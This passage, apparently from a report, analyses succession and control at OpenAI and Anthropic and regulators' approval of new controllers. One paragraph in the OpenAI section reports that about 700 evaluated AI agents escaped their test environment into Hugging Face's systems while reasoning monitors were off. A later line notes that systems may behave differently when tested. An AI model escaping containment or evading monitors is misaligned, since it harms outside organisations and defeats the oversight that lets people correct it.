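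Jennings had standing to object because a Delaware attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to help. OpenAI's founding purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, so the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those people as "all of humanity." In May 2025 OpenAI backed down. In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit would stay in control and also become a significant shareholder. Taylor, who chairs the board, later acknowledged in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that OpenAI had changed the plan in discussions with the two states.

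Both attorneys general let the revised plan go ahead in October 2025, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" it. The business became OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years.

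The Foundation controls the Group through a special class of stock, Class N, not through its 26% stake. Class N gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the Group's directors, and the power to remove them. The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) also requires the Foundation's written approval before the Group changes its mission, agrees to a sale of the company, issues more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, creates other shares that vote on directors.

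| | November 2023 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the nonprofit's directors | The nonprofit's directors | The Foundation's directors |
| Who picks the business's directors | The nonprofit's board controlled the business itself | The Foundation's board |
| Who can remove the business's directors | The nonprofit's board | The Foundation's board, or two-thirds of the shareholders' votes within a yearly limit |
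| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The nonprofit's board | The Group's board |
| Whose interests the directors serve | The mission came before investors | Only the mission on safety and security, a balance on everything else |

Shareholders have a new power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a campaign group that includes a former OpenAI employee, explains that shareholders can dismiss Group directors by a two-thirds vote but cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes must support it. If new share issues reduced the Foundation's stake to 15%, 78% would be enough. Shareholders could therefore punish a director for being too cautious, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

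### The safety committee and the attorneys general

The conditions are strictest on safety. On safety and security questions, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance its mission against other interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the Group to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but not the Group's. He can attend all the Group's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

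The attorneys general gave themselves some of the tools that the people protecting Ben & Jerry's lacked. The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission for the Group or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors. The state can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense. Senior Group executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

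However, an attorney general who objects during the Foundation's 21 days' notice cannot veto its consent and would have to persuade a judge in time. The memorandum also lets the Foundation's own board decide whether ever to give up the Class N stock. Attorneys general are elected, so the official who enforces the conditions in ten years may have different priorities from the two who negotiated them.

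There is some evidence that the committee uses its authority. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) treats this as encouraging but notes that the public does not know which models were involved or why.

The committee faced a harder test two months later, when OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that AI agents it was evaluating had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI did not realize for a week that they were its own. The monitors it uses to read models' reasoning had not been running on those evaluations. Anthropic and Meta have also had models gain access to other organizations' systems, though Not For Private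 Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs, which went back to May. The power to halt releases could not have prevented the damage, because it happened before any release. The committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, but its members are part-time directors and there is no public sign that they have their own staff.

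### Two boards with nearly the same members

When the recapitalization closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* called the two boards virtually identical and said that the Foundation's members largely defer to Altman. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* dates the problem to November 2023 at the latest. Weissman's claim was too strong when he made it, because the old board had tried to impose the nonprofit's values, and Kolter's testimony about the delays has since weakened it further.

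Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that the final terms protect the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did. But she added that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The overlap has a practical advantage, since Foundation directors who attend the Group's meetings hear about problems without having to ask. To limit the conflict of interest, the conditions require directors on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties, and most of the Group's directors must be independent of management. The Foundation also had to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not serve on the Group's board.

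In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. He attends the Group's board meetings as a nonvoting observer, so his arrival appears to meet the requirement about seven weeks before the deadline. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there is a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce it enough. He said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. His appointment suggests that the board was not looking only for agreeable members.

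By contrast, the other recent appointees, David Vélez and Robin Vince, each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain. They joined both boards in July 2026.

### What Musk v. Altman settled

Musk's lawsuit could have upset this arrangement. He sought $150 billion over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reported that he lost in May 2026. The jury found that he had sued too late, so it did not decide whether the founders had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a charity, or whether the new structure serves the mission. Musk said he would appeal, and no appeal court appears to have ruled by early December. If he won, the court would probably order a new hearing of his claims rather than rule on who should control OpenAI.

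The verdict left the Foundation's powers unchanged and removed the most immediate legal threat to them. It also left the two attorneys general as the main outsiders who can enforce the mission. The trial produced useful testimony, including Kolter's. When asked whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, Taylor described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." This is an odd way for the chair of both boards to describe the body with final authority over safety, though it may be a fair account of who does the daily work.

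### What OpenAI has disclosed about succession

OpenAI does not appear to have published a plan for replacing Altman. The closest thing to a sign of one is the growing role of its president, Greg Brockman. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) reported in July that he would run the ChatGPT business. By late August he was in charge of day-to-day operations while Altman remained chief executive, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge. Several other senior executives had left, leaving the board fewer insiders to choose from. Brockman sits on neither board.

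Little is public about the Foundation's future directors either. The current directors choose their successors, as Bosch's voting partners do, and OpenAI does not appear to have published term limits or selection criteria. Nobody else has a formal say in who joins the Foundation's board, whereas employees elect some of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's board and judges have helped to choose the Reuters trustees. The attorneys general can object to what directors do but did not reserve any right to approve their appointment. As of September 2026, the Foundation had no chief executive.

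The terms of a stock-market listing are still unknown. In June, Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had filed a confidential draft prospectus but had not decided when to list. Parekh gives 2027 as the target. If the Group's charter stays as it is, people who buy the shares will have no say in appointing directors, though they could join a two-thirds vote to remove some. Underwriters may press for a more familiar arrangement. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive a listing.

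### If Altman died suddenly

Altman's death would not transfer control to anyone. Even if he owned shares, his heirs could not use them to appoint directors, because only the Foundation's Class N stock carries that right. The Group's board would name an acting chief executive, probably Brockman, and the Foundation would fill Altman's seats on both boards. If Altman became incapacitated, the directors could replace him by majority vote without a medical or court finding. SpaceX's directors could not replace Musk on their own.

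Choosing a permanent successor would be harder, partly because OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions the rule on safety and security covers. If appointing a chief executive is an ordinary business decision, the Group's directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests and may prefer the candidate whom investors like. But Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's safety framework, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, subject to the safety committee. The new chief executive will therefore make some of the company's most important safety decisions, which is a good argument for letting the directors consider only the mission when they choose. They could adopt that reading of the rule now, before there are any candidates.

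Employees could still put pressure on the board by threatening to leave, as they did in 2023. Those with shares in a company about to go public would have a great deal to lose from a disputed appointment, and rivals would be hiring. But a mass departure might be harder to organize without Altman, because in 2023 the staff were threatening to follow him to Microsoft. The directors would have the most freedom if they chose an insider whom the researchers already trusted. If they wanted a cautious outsider, they would have to win over a workforce that rejected Emmett Shear within two days.

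### If the Foundation's board came to share management's interests

Suppose the Foundation has ten directors, eight of whom also sit on the Group's board, and over several years those eight come to see OpenAI's success and the mission as the same thing. If the safety committee then wants to hold back a model, the eight cannot overrule it on that release without breaking the agreements with the states. But they can outvote the two independent directors to replace the committee's members, or to narrow its authority if they warn the attorneys general first.

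The eight directors could oppose a delay without being greedy. In September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, which it plans to spend on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. If a delay cut the Group's value by $40 billion, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion, or ten times the minimum it planned to spend in its first year of large grants. A director could sincerely conclude that the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented. The warrant adds to the pressure, since it pays out only if the share price rises tenfold in time. A trustee with no stake in the profits would not face this pressure.

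In that situation Class N stock would protect management. Shareholders could not elect a new board, and a hostile bidder could not get control by buying shares. Not For Private Gain cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers for the nonprofit while Musk was trying to buy it. The company's defenders can correctly answer that a mission needs protection from bidders too, and that the same stock would serve a vigilant board just as well. Whether the stock protects the mission or management therefore depends largely on eight or ten board members whom the public does not choose.

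An attorney general could sue directors who neglected the mission, but would first have to learn of the neglect. Christiano wrote that the rest of the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results." As of September 2026, OpenAI had not published the contract that gives the safety committee its right of approval or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

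## Anthropic: a founders' share and a trust

Anthropic has had to disclose more about its own succession than OpenAI has, because it went public. It closed its offering on November 20, having sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The buyers will have almost no say in who runs Anthropic, because a company owned by the seven co-founders has just over half the votes at shareholders' meetings and a trust chooses most of the directors.

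### Five classes of stock

The public can buy only Class A shares, which have one vote each. Anthropic's *S-1/A-3* (2026), a version of the prospectus dated three days before the closing, lists four other classes.

| Class | Who owns it | Votes | Part of the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote, split among all holders | Yes |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
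| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Amazon, Google, other partners and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The general vote covers mergers, shareholder proposals and the election of the other three directors. Class F shares carry 50.1% of that vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. The founders can therefore fill three seats and block a sale of the company, but they can't choose a majority of the board.

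That power belongs to the trust. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports that when Anthropic created the trust in 2023, it could elect one of five directors, rising later to two and then three. It now elects four of seven, according to the final prospectus as described in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). One of those four seats needs an additional approval. If that approval belongs to the founders, the trustees can fill only three seats freely, one short of a majority.

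Anthropic has two controllers, because the trust elects most of the directors and the founders decide most shareholder votes.

Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the offering, before the underwriters bought their extra shares. Neither company can vote its shares, which are Class N. If either sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares become Class A and carry one vote each, but this only divides the 49.9% among more people.

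Class E is the least familiar of the five. It gives employees a vote but no money, and they lose the vote if they go to work for a rival, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

The founders could keep their votes while owning very little. Each of the seven has about 240 million Class A shares, so together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and 50.1% of the general vote. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away as much as 98% and still have a say over Class F. If all seven gave away that much, they would own about 0.2%, far below the one-eleventh that a founder needs to hold half the votes with ordinary ten-vote shares.

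Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula shows why investors might worry. Founders who own 2% of the company would gain from a decision that cost it $5 billion if the decision was worth more than $100 million to them privately. The trust's four directors are the main protection against such a decision, and SpaceX's shareholders have no similar protection.

### What happens as the founders leave

The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. If a majority can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days.

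Lichtenberg does not specify whether "most" means most of the original seven founders or most of those who remain. The two readings give the same result today but will give very different ones as founders leave.

| Founders still in the LLC | Needed to direct the 50.1%, if "most" means those remaining | Needed, if "most" means the original seven |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | Four | Four |
| Five | Three | Four |
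| Three | Two | Impossible, so the share always follows Class A |
| Two, during the 90 days | Two | Impossible |
| One, during the 90 days | One | Impossible |
| Fewer than three, after 90 days | The share no longer exists | The share no longer exists |

On the first reading, power becomes more concentrated as founders leave. If the Amodeis, who are brother and sister, were among the last three, the two of them could elect three of Anthropic's directors and veto its sale. For up to 90 days, one person could do so alone. On the second reading, the remaining founders would lose these powers as soon as a fourth member left, because three people can't make a majority of seven. Class F would still exist, but its votes would only repeat what the Class A holders had decided.

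A deadlock works the same way at any size. Suppose three founders favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while the Class A holders back it by 60% to 40%. Class F's 50.1 points would divide in the same proportion, about 30 for and 20 against, so the combined vote would match the Class A result. The seventh founder therefore decides whether the founders or the Class A holders settle the question.

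The founders would still have some influence in a deadlock through their Class A shares. Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund hold Class N shares amounting to about a third of the company, so the founders' tenth of the company is about a seventh of Class A. Dario Amodei may have more influence than the other founders, because two charities that own shares have given him irrevocable proxies to vote them. Who votes donated shares could matter more as the founders give shares away.

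Nobody can say when Class F will end, because it depends on five founders leaving the LLC. If each founder has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, for any reason, five departures would take about 22 years on average. At 10% a year, they would take about 11. These figures assume that founders leave independently, which may be wrong, since a quarrel could cause several to leave at once. Still, Class F will likely last longer than the seven or ten years that most sunset proposals allow.

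### If a founder dies

The rule counts founders who remain in the LLC, so a death should reduce the number by one. It would take five deaths or departures to end Class F, and the remaining members would keep voting the share until then. At Alphabet, by contrast, the death of either founder would end their joint majority within nine months.

The agreement among the founders, which Anthropic filed as an exhibit to its prospectus, governs what happens to a dead member's place. Delaware's default rules for limited liability companies, which members can change by agreement, are a useful guide to what such an agreement has to cover. By default, a dead member's executor can use the member's rights to settle the estate, and a court-appointed representative can likewise use the rights of a member whom a court has found incompetent. An heir becomes a voting member only if the other members agree.

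Inheritance matters less at Anthropic than at SpaceX or Meta. Class F pays nothing, so it holds no wealth for a family to inherit, and the founders' children would inherit Class A shares with ordinary votes. Having seven founders also protects against the problem that paralysed Viacom, because if one became too ill to vote, four of the other six could still direct the share.

Anthropic's prospectus describes the seven founders as "initially" the LLC's only members, which leaves room for others to join. Newcomers could not keep Class F in existence as long as the 90-day rule counts only the original seven. But if the agreement gave newcomers a vote, three founders could share the 50.1% with people they had picked, giving the founders' successors some of the power that the rule seems designed to end.

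If Dario Amodei died suddenly, the surviving founders would elect someone to his board seat and the board would appoint a new chief executive. Directors chosen by the trust would have a majority in that decision if all four seats were full. The founders could not impose a candidate, although their standing with the staff would give them a lot of influence.

### After Class F ends

Class A holders would then elect three directors and decide every other general vote. Anthropic would also divide its directors into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, with only one group up for election in any year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

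This would slow down a takeover. If the three general seats fell into different groups, a bidder who had bought most of the Class A shares would need three annual meetings to fill them all, and would then have only three of the seven seats. But big American companies have mostly moved towards electing all their directors every year this century, because staggered terms also protect directors who are doing badly.

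If Class F ended, the trust alone would control the company. Shareholders would gain a veto over mergers and a minority of the board, but dispersed shareholders could not remove a careful chief executive as long as the trustees supported her.

Creditors could put pressure on Anthropic's board that shareholders can't. According to Zinner, Anthropic has about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for chips, at 9% interest, or 13% for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach. Anthropic expects to raise about $117 billion from selling shares, after fees, so it can pay its bills for now. But MPower's directors gave up control of their board to lenders when the company ran out of cash. If a board appointed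 by Anthropic's trust slowed the company down for safety, it would have the same bills and less revenue to pay them.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone else will hold the trust's share. It wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change," and if someone not bound by the mission acquired Class T, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This protection is weaker than it may sound, because the new holder would choose those directors. The listing has made the purpose easier to enforce in one way, because a shareholder can now sue over it with a $2 million stake, which is only about 24,000 shares at the offering price.

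### How the trustees are chosen

The trust has five seats. The trustees choose their own successors, as Bosch's voting partners do, and they decide by majority vote. Each serves a one-year term that they can renew without limit.

The trustees must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee before they appoint a new trustee. Most listed companies need independent directors on that committee, but Nasdaq exempts companies with a controller, and Anthropic counts as one because of the trust. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The notice requirement gives the committee no veto, but it lets an executive learn in advance who will help choose most of the board that supervises her.

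One-year terms make mistakes easy to correct. If a trustee stops turning up, the others can decline to renew the appointment, whereas a bad heir at Meta could stay for decades. They also make dissent risky, since three trustees who agree can drop the other two within a year.

The trust's membership has changed quickly. The four trustees in October 2026 were the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, who was appointed in July; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist appointed in October. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined in January, as Anthropic (2026) announced, but was no longer a trustee by October. Half of the trustees had therefore served for less than six months when the company went public.

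The trustees have also been slow to use their power at least once. Jay Kreps, a director they had appointed, resigned in May 2026. His seat was still empty on October 7, when *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), urged the trust to fill it. The vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the charter in force at the time let the chief executive break a tie. For about five months, the trust therefore lacked the majority it was entitled to appoint, and Amodei could have decided any vote that split the two groups.

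### Who can overrule or remove the trust

Critics have asked for years whether shareholders could get rid of the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that they apparently could overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, examined an earlier version of the charter and concluded nearly the opposite. On that reading, Class T lasted until the trust gave it up, and Anthropic could not weaken the trust in the meantime. The post called this reading "crazy" and suspected a misunderstanding.

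The September 2026 charter pointed the same way. According to loops, shareholders could convert Class T into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent, so any way of removing the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still called the trust opaque on October 22. Four days later Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus, so that complaint is now largely out of date.

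The reported threshold for overruling the trust is 85%. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the founders and employees can overrule it together. They could reach even this high threshold, depending on whose votes count towards it.

In the general vote, Class F gives the founders 50.1%, and their own Class A shares add about seven points, for a total of about 57%. They would need another 28 points. Employees could provide those only if they owned about two-thirds of the remaining Class A shares, which is hard to believe of a company with so many outside investors.

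If overruling the trust is one of the "certain limited matters" on which Class E votes, and Class F still has 50.1% of the count, the employees would need another 34.9% to reach the 85% threshold. A large enough block of Class E could supply that without any outside shareholder agreeing. Mowshowitz's claim makes sense only if the votes work roughly like this. The threshold would then protect the trust strongly against investors but much less against the company's own management and staff.

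How much weaker depends on how independent the staff are. The founders hire and promote them, and anyone who resigns to join a rival loses the vote, so the voters would be the people who had chosen to stay, often with valuable shares. But many joined because of the company's stated concern about safety, and nearly all the staff would have to agree. Agreement on that scale is possible within days. At OpenAI in 2023, about 91% of the staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

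The founders' departure would make the trust harder to remove. As long as Class F exists and counts towards the 85%, nobody can overrule the trust without the founders. Once Class F lapses, the largest block of votes is gone, and the trust's opponents would have to assemble 85% from thousands of shareholders and employees. The trustees would then be close to permanent, and only their fellow trustees could remove them.

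Very few outsiders could challenge the trustees if they drifted from the trust's purpose. The original design allows enforcement by the company and by groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. By contrast, OpenAI's conditions give two attorneys general a right to information and let them enforce the conditions in court.

### If the founders and the trustees disagreed

Suppose the trustees decide that a model Anthropic is about to release is too dangerous, and the founders disagree. Three trustees agree to remove any of the trust's four directors who won't support a delay and appoint others who will. The new majority postpones the release and dismisses Amodei if he refuses to comply. Unlike the committee at Dow Jones, the trustees would not need to persuade a judge first.

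The founders would still have three board seats but would lose every vote, four to three. They could ask the staff to help them overrule the trust, or the staff could threaten to leave for a rival. OpenAI's staff had only the second option. A formal vote might be better than a threatened walkout, because the trustees could explain themselves and the staff could vote against them without resigning. It would also give the founders a lawful way to win, which the OpenAI directors' opponents lacked.

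The founders' and employees' power to overrule the trust would also protect safety if the trustees decided that a cautious founder was wasting the company's lead and replaced the directors who supported him. Whether that power is a flaw depends on which group stays more careful, which nobody knows in advance.

Early notice of a dispute would help the trustees. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter required the company to notify them before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. That earlier version required five days' notice of a large share transfer, while OpenAI's nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice. Five days is enough for a trust that can replace directors by itself, if its part-time members are paying attention.

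### Anthropic's case for the structure

Anthropic argues in its filing that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), Ya Libnan's copy of a Reuters report. The founders had no extra votes until the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. The trust provides a check on the founders. In announcing Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) stressed that the trustees own no equity and are independent of both management and investors.

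Anthropic's arrangement fits the argument for mission continuity better than SpaceX's or Meta's, because once most of the founders have left, their protected votes end and power passes to people who can't profit from the company.

Anthropic also reports more than the law requires of a public benefit corporation. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is public and ends with a commentary by the trust, and a new report is supposed to appear every year. This gives outsiders a regular chance to see whether the trustees disagree with the company.

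Some large investors want extra votes to end or face a renewal vote within seven years. Class F has neither limit, and the founders could easily hold it for three times as long. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely. That is too strong if it means forever, but it is a fair description of the next decade or two. The seven founders also do little to check one another if they agree about most things, as people who start a company together usually do.

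The pressure on the structure will probably grow, as Kahn noted before the listing in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). Employees and early investors can now sell at a public price, so the cost of a delay, once abstract to them, will show in the share price within minutes. The law professor Roberto Tallarita discussed the same tension with Kevin Frazier in a podcast about the filing, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026). Class A holders can't vote a director out over a delay, but staff whose savings are in the stock may start to want what those holders want.

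### Whether the trust is equipped to judge safety

Mowshowitz's sharpest criticism is that the trust is a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its membership supports this. Anthropic describes the trust as a group with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. But its four sitting trustees came from global health, national security policy, economics and physics, and none made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, who did have a career in AI safety, was one of the trust's first five members. He left in 2024 and is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

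The trustees might answer that their job is to choose good directors, not to evaluate models, and that a former central banker or the head of a large charity is good at judging people. That answer would be more convincing if the directors they chose had the missing expertise. Those directors have included Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. In October, Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee. Running a drug company is relevant experience, since drug companies must prove to regulators that a product is safe before selling it. But a professor of machine learning chairs OpenAI's equivalent committee, and Christiano is a member.

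The gap matters more because, on Mowshowitz's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have its AI improve itself, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it can't do this. Deciding whether the self-improvement is going safely means judging tests of systems that may behave differently when tested. A trustee without the background can ask good questions but may not recognize a wrong answer, and the people best placed to explain are company employees.

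Hiring independent technical staff would help, as would letting the trustees commission their own tests. The simplest step is to appoint a trustee with a technical background. The trust's fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

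## Government approval of a new controller

Anthropic's trustees can appoint a new trustee without anyone's permission, and no official has to decide whether the person who inherits Musk's votes is fit to run an AI company. By contrast, anyone who takes control of an American nuclear plant, bank or television station needs a regulator's approval. This requirement protects the public from unfit owners, but it also gives the government bargaining power.

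### Nuclear plants, banks and television stations

Nuclear power has the strictest rule. The federal regulation on reactors, eCFR's *Transfer of licenses*, bars any transfer of control over a licence unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) consents in writing. This includes indirect transfers, in which the same company keeps running the plant but its parent gets a new owner. Under the matching rule for uranium and thorium licences, NRC's *Inalienability of licenses*, an application must identify the new controller, describe its technical and financial qualifications, and in some cases show that there is money to clean up the site. The Commission must then find that the transfer complies with the Atomic Energy Act. NRC's *Reactor License Transfers* reports more than 115 reviews of reactor applications since 1999, so the process is a normal part of utility mergers.

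Bank takeovers, by contrast, can go ahead if the regulator doesn't object in time. Under eCFR's *Transactions requiring prior notice*, a buyer must give the Federal Reserve 60 days' written notice before acquiring control of a bank holding company or of a state bank that the Federal Reserve supervises. Before the notice period ends, the Federal Reserve can disapprove on several grounds, including the buyer's competence, experience, integrity or finances. Acquiring a quarter of the votes always counts as control, and acquiring a tenth sometimes does.

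The test for broadcasters is much vaguer. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must find that a transfer serves "the public interest, convenience, and necessity," a phrase from the statute that the FCC quotes in its guidance to licence holders. The law sets no deadline for the decision.

The three industries differ most when a controller dies. The nuclear rule covers involuntary transfers and makes no exception for death, but the question rarely comes up because most reactors belong to utilities with thousands of shareholders. Bank heirs are reviewed later, so they can vote their shares before anyone has judged them fit. According to the copy of the rule on LegalFix, people who inherit bank shares can notify the regulator up to 90 days afterwards instead of in advance. They may still need approval, as the National Law Review explains, and regulators have caught heirs who never filed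 by checking the names of large shareholders when the bank applied for a merger.

A broadcaster must tell the FCC promptly when its controller dies. It then has 30 days to apply for the FCC's consent to transfer control to whoever can succeed under the law governing the estate, according to CustomsMobile's *Application for involuntary assignment of license or transfer of control*. This successor is usually an executor, who can run the company while the family settles the will.

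| | Nuclear plants | Banks | Broadcasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Technical and financial qualifications, and no foreign control | Competence, integrity, finances and competition | The public interest |
| Timing | Consent before control passes | 60 days' notice, and silence counts as consent | Consent before control passes |
| If the controller dies | No exception | Notice within 90 days afterwards | Application within 30 days |

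One frontier developer, xAI, probably falls under these rules already through SpaceX, which holds FCC licences for its Starlink satellites. The satellite rules also require an application when control passes involuntarily, so whoever took over Musk's votes would need the FCC's consent to control SpaceX, and xAI with it. But the FCC would be assessing them as the owner of a satellite network, and it has no particular expertise in AI.

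### Reviews that stopped a deal

In 2017 Sinclair, a large owner of American television stations, agreed to buy its rival Tribune for $3.9 billion. To stay within the limits on station ownership, it offered to sell some stations, including Tribune's flagship in Chicago, to buyers with ties to Sinclair's controlling family. The FCC suspected that Sinclair would go on running those stations, and in July 2018 the commissioners voted unanimously to send the case to an administrative judge. Tribune abandoned the deal three weeks later.

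Standard General, an investment fund, lost its bid for the station owner Tegna in much the same way. In February 2023, FCC staff sent the $5.4 billion deal to a judge to examine whether it would raise prices for viewers and lead to layoffs of local journalists. The fund's financing expired in May, before any hearing took place.

The FCC's delay was enough to stop both deals, so it never formally rejected either. Buyers' loans expire and sellers lose patience, but an heir can wait for years. A slow review therefore stops a sale more easily than an inheritance, and interim arrangements matter more when control passes by death.

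Nuclear regulators have applied a clearer rule. UniStar, which wanted to build a reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, began as a joint venture between the American company Constellation and the French utility EDF. Constellation sold its half to EDF in 2010. American law forbids giving a reactor licence to a company under foreign control, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing board ruled in 2012 that UniStar was ineligible, and the Commission upheld the ruling in 2013. UniStar was applying for a new licence, not a transfer, but its application failed because of the change of owner. Regulators did not have to judge EDF's motives, and EDF had no reason to offer unrelated concessions, because none would have helped.

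### Paramount and Skydance

When the Redstone family agreed to sell control of Paramount in 2024, the deal needed the FCC's approval because Paramount owned CBS and its television stations. President Trump was suing CBS over how *60 Minutes* had edited an interview with Kamala Harris, his opponent in the 2024 election. Many lawyers thought the suit was weak. Paramount settled it in early July 2025 for $16 million and said the suit had nothing to do with the merger.

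Three weeks later the FCC approved the deal by two votes to one. Skydance, the buyer, had first promised that Paramount's programmes would reflect a range of political viewpoints. It also agreed to end Paramount's diversity programmes and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Paramount, Skydance Win Merger Approval, Set Aug. 7 Closing Date* (2025), to employ an ombudsman for two years to assess complaints of bias. Fortune (2025) reported that Skydance would also carry out a "comprehensive review" of CBS. In the approval announcement (FCC, 2025), the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, welcomed the commitments and said that Americans no longer trusted the national news media.

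In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), the dissenting commissioner accused the FCC of using its power to press Paramount into a private settlement. FIRE (2025), a free-speech group, called the episode "an unconstitutional shakedown from start to finish." Public Knowledge's *FCC Formally Approves Paramount Global/Skydance Media Merger* described the conditions as unprecedented. Nobody has published proof of an explicit bargain, and the new owners may have wanted some of the changes anyway. But the $16 million settlement was only 0.2% of the value of the $8 billion deal, which had been waiting for nearly a year, according to TV Technology's *FCC Approves $8 Billion Skydance-Paramount Merger*. It is sensible for a company in that position to pay even if it expects to win in court.

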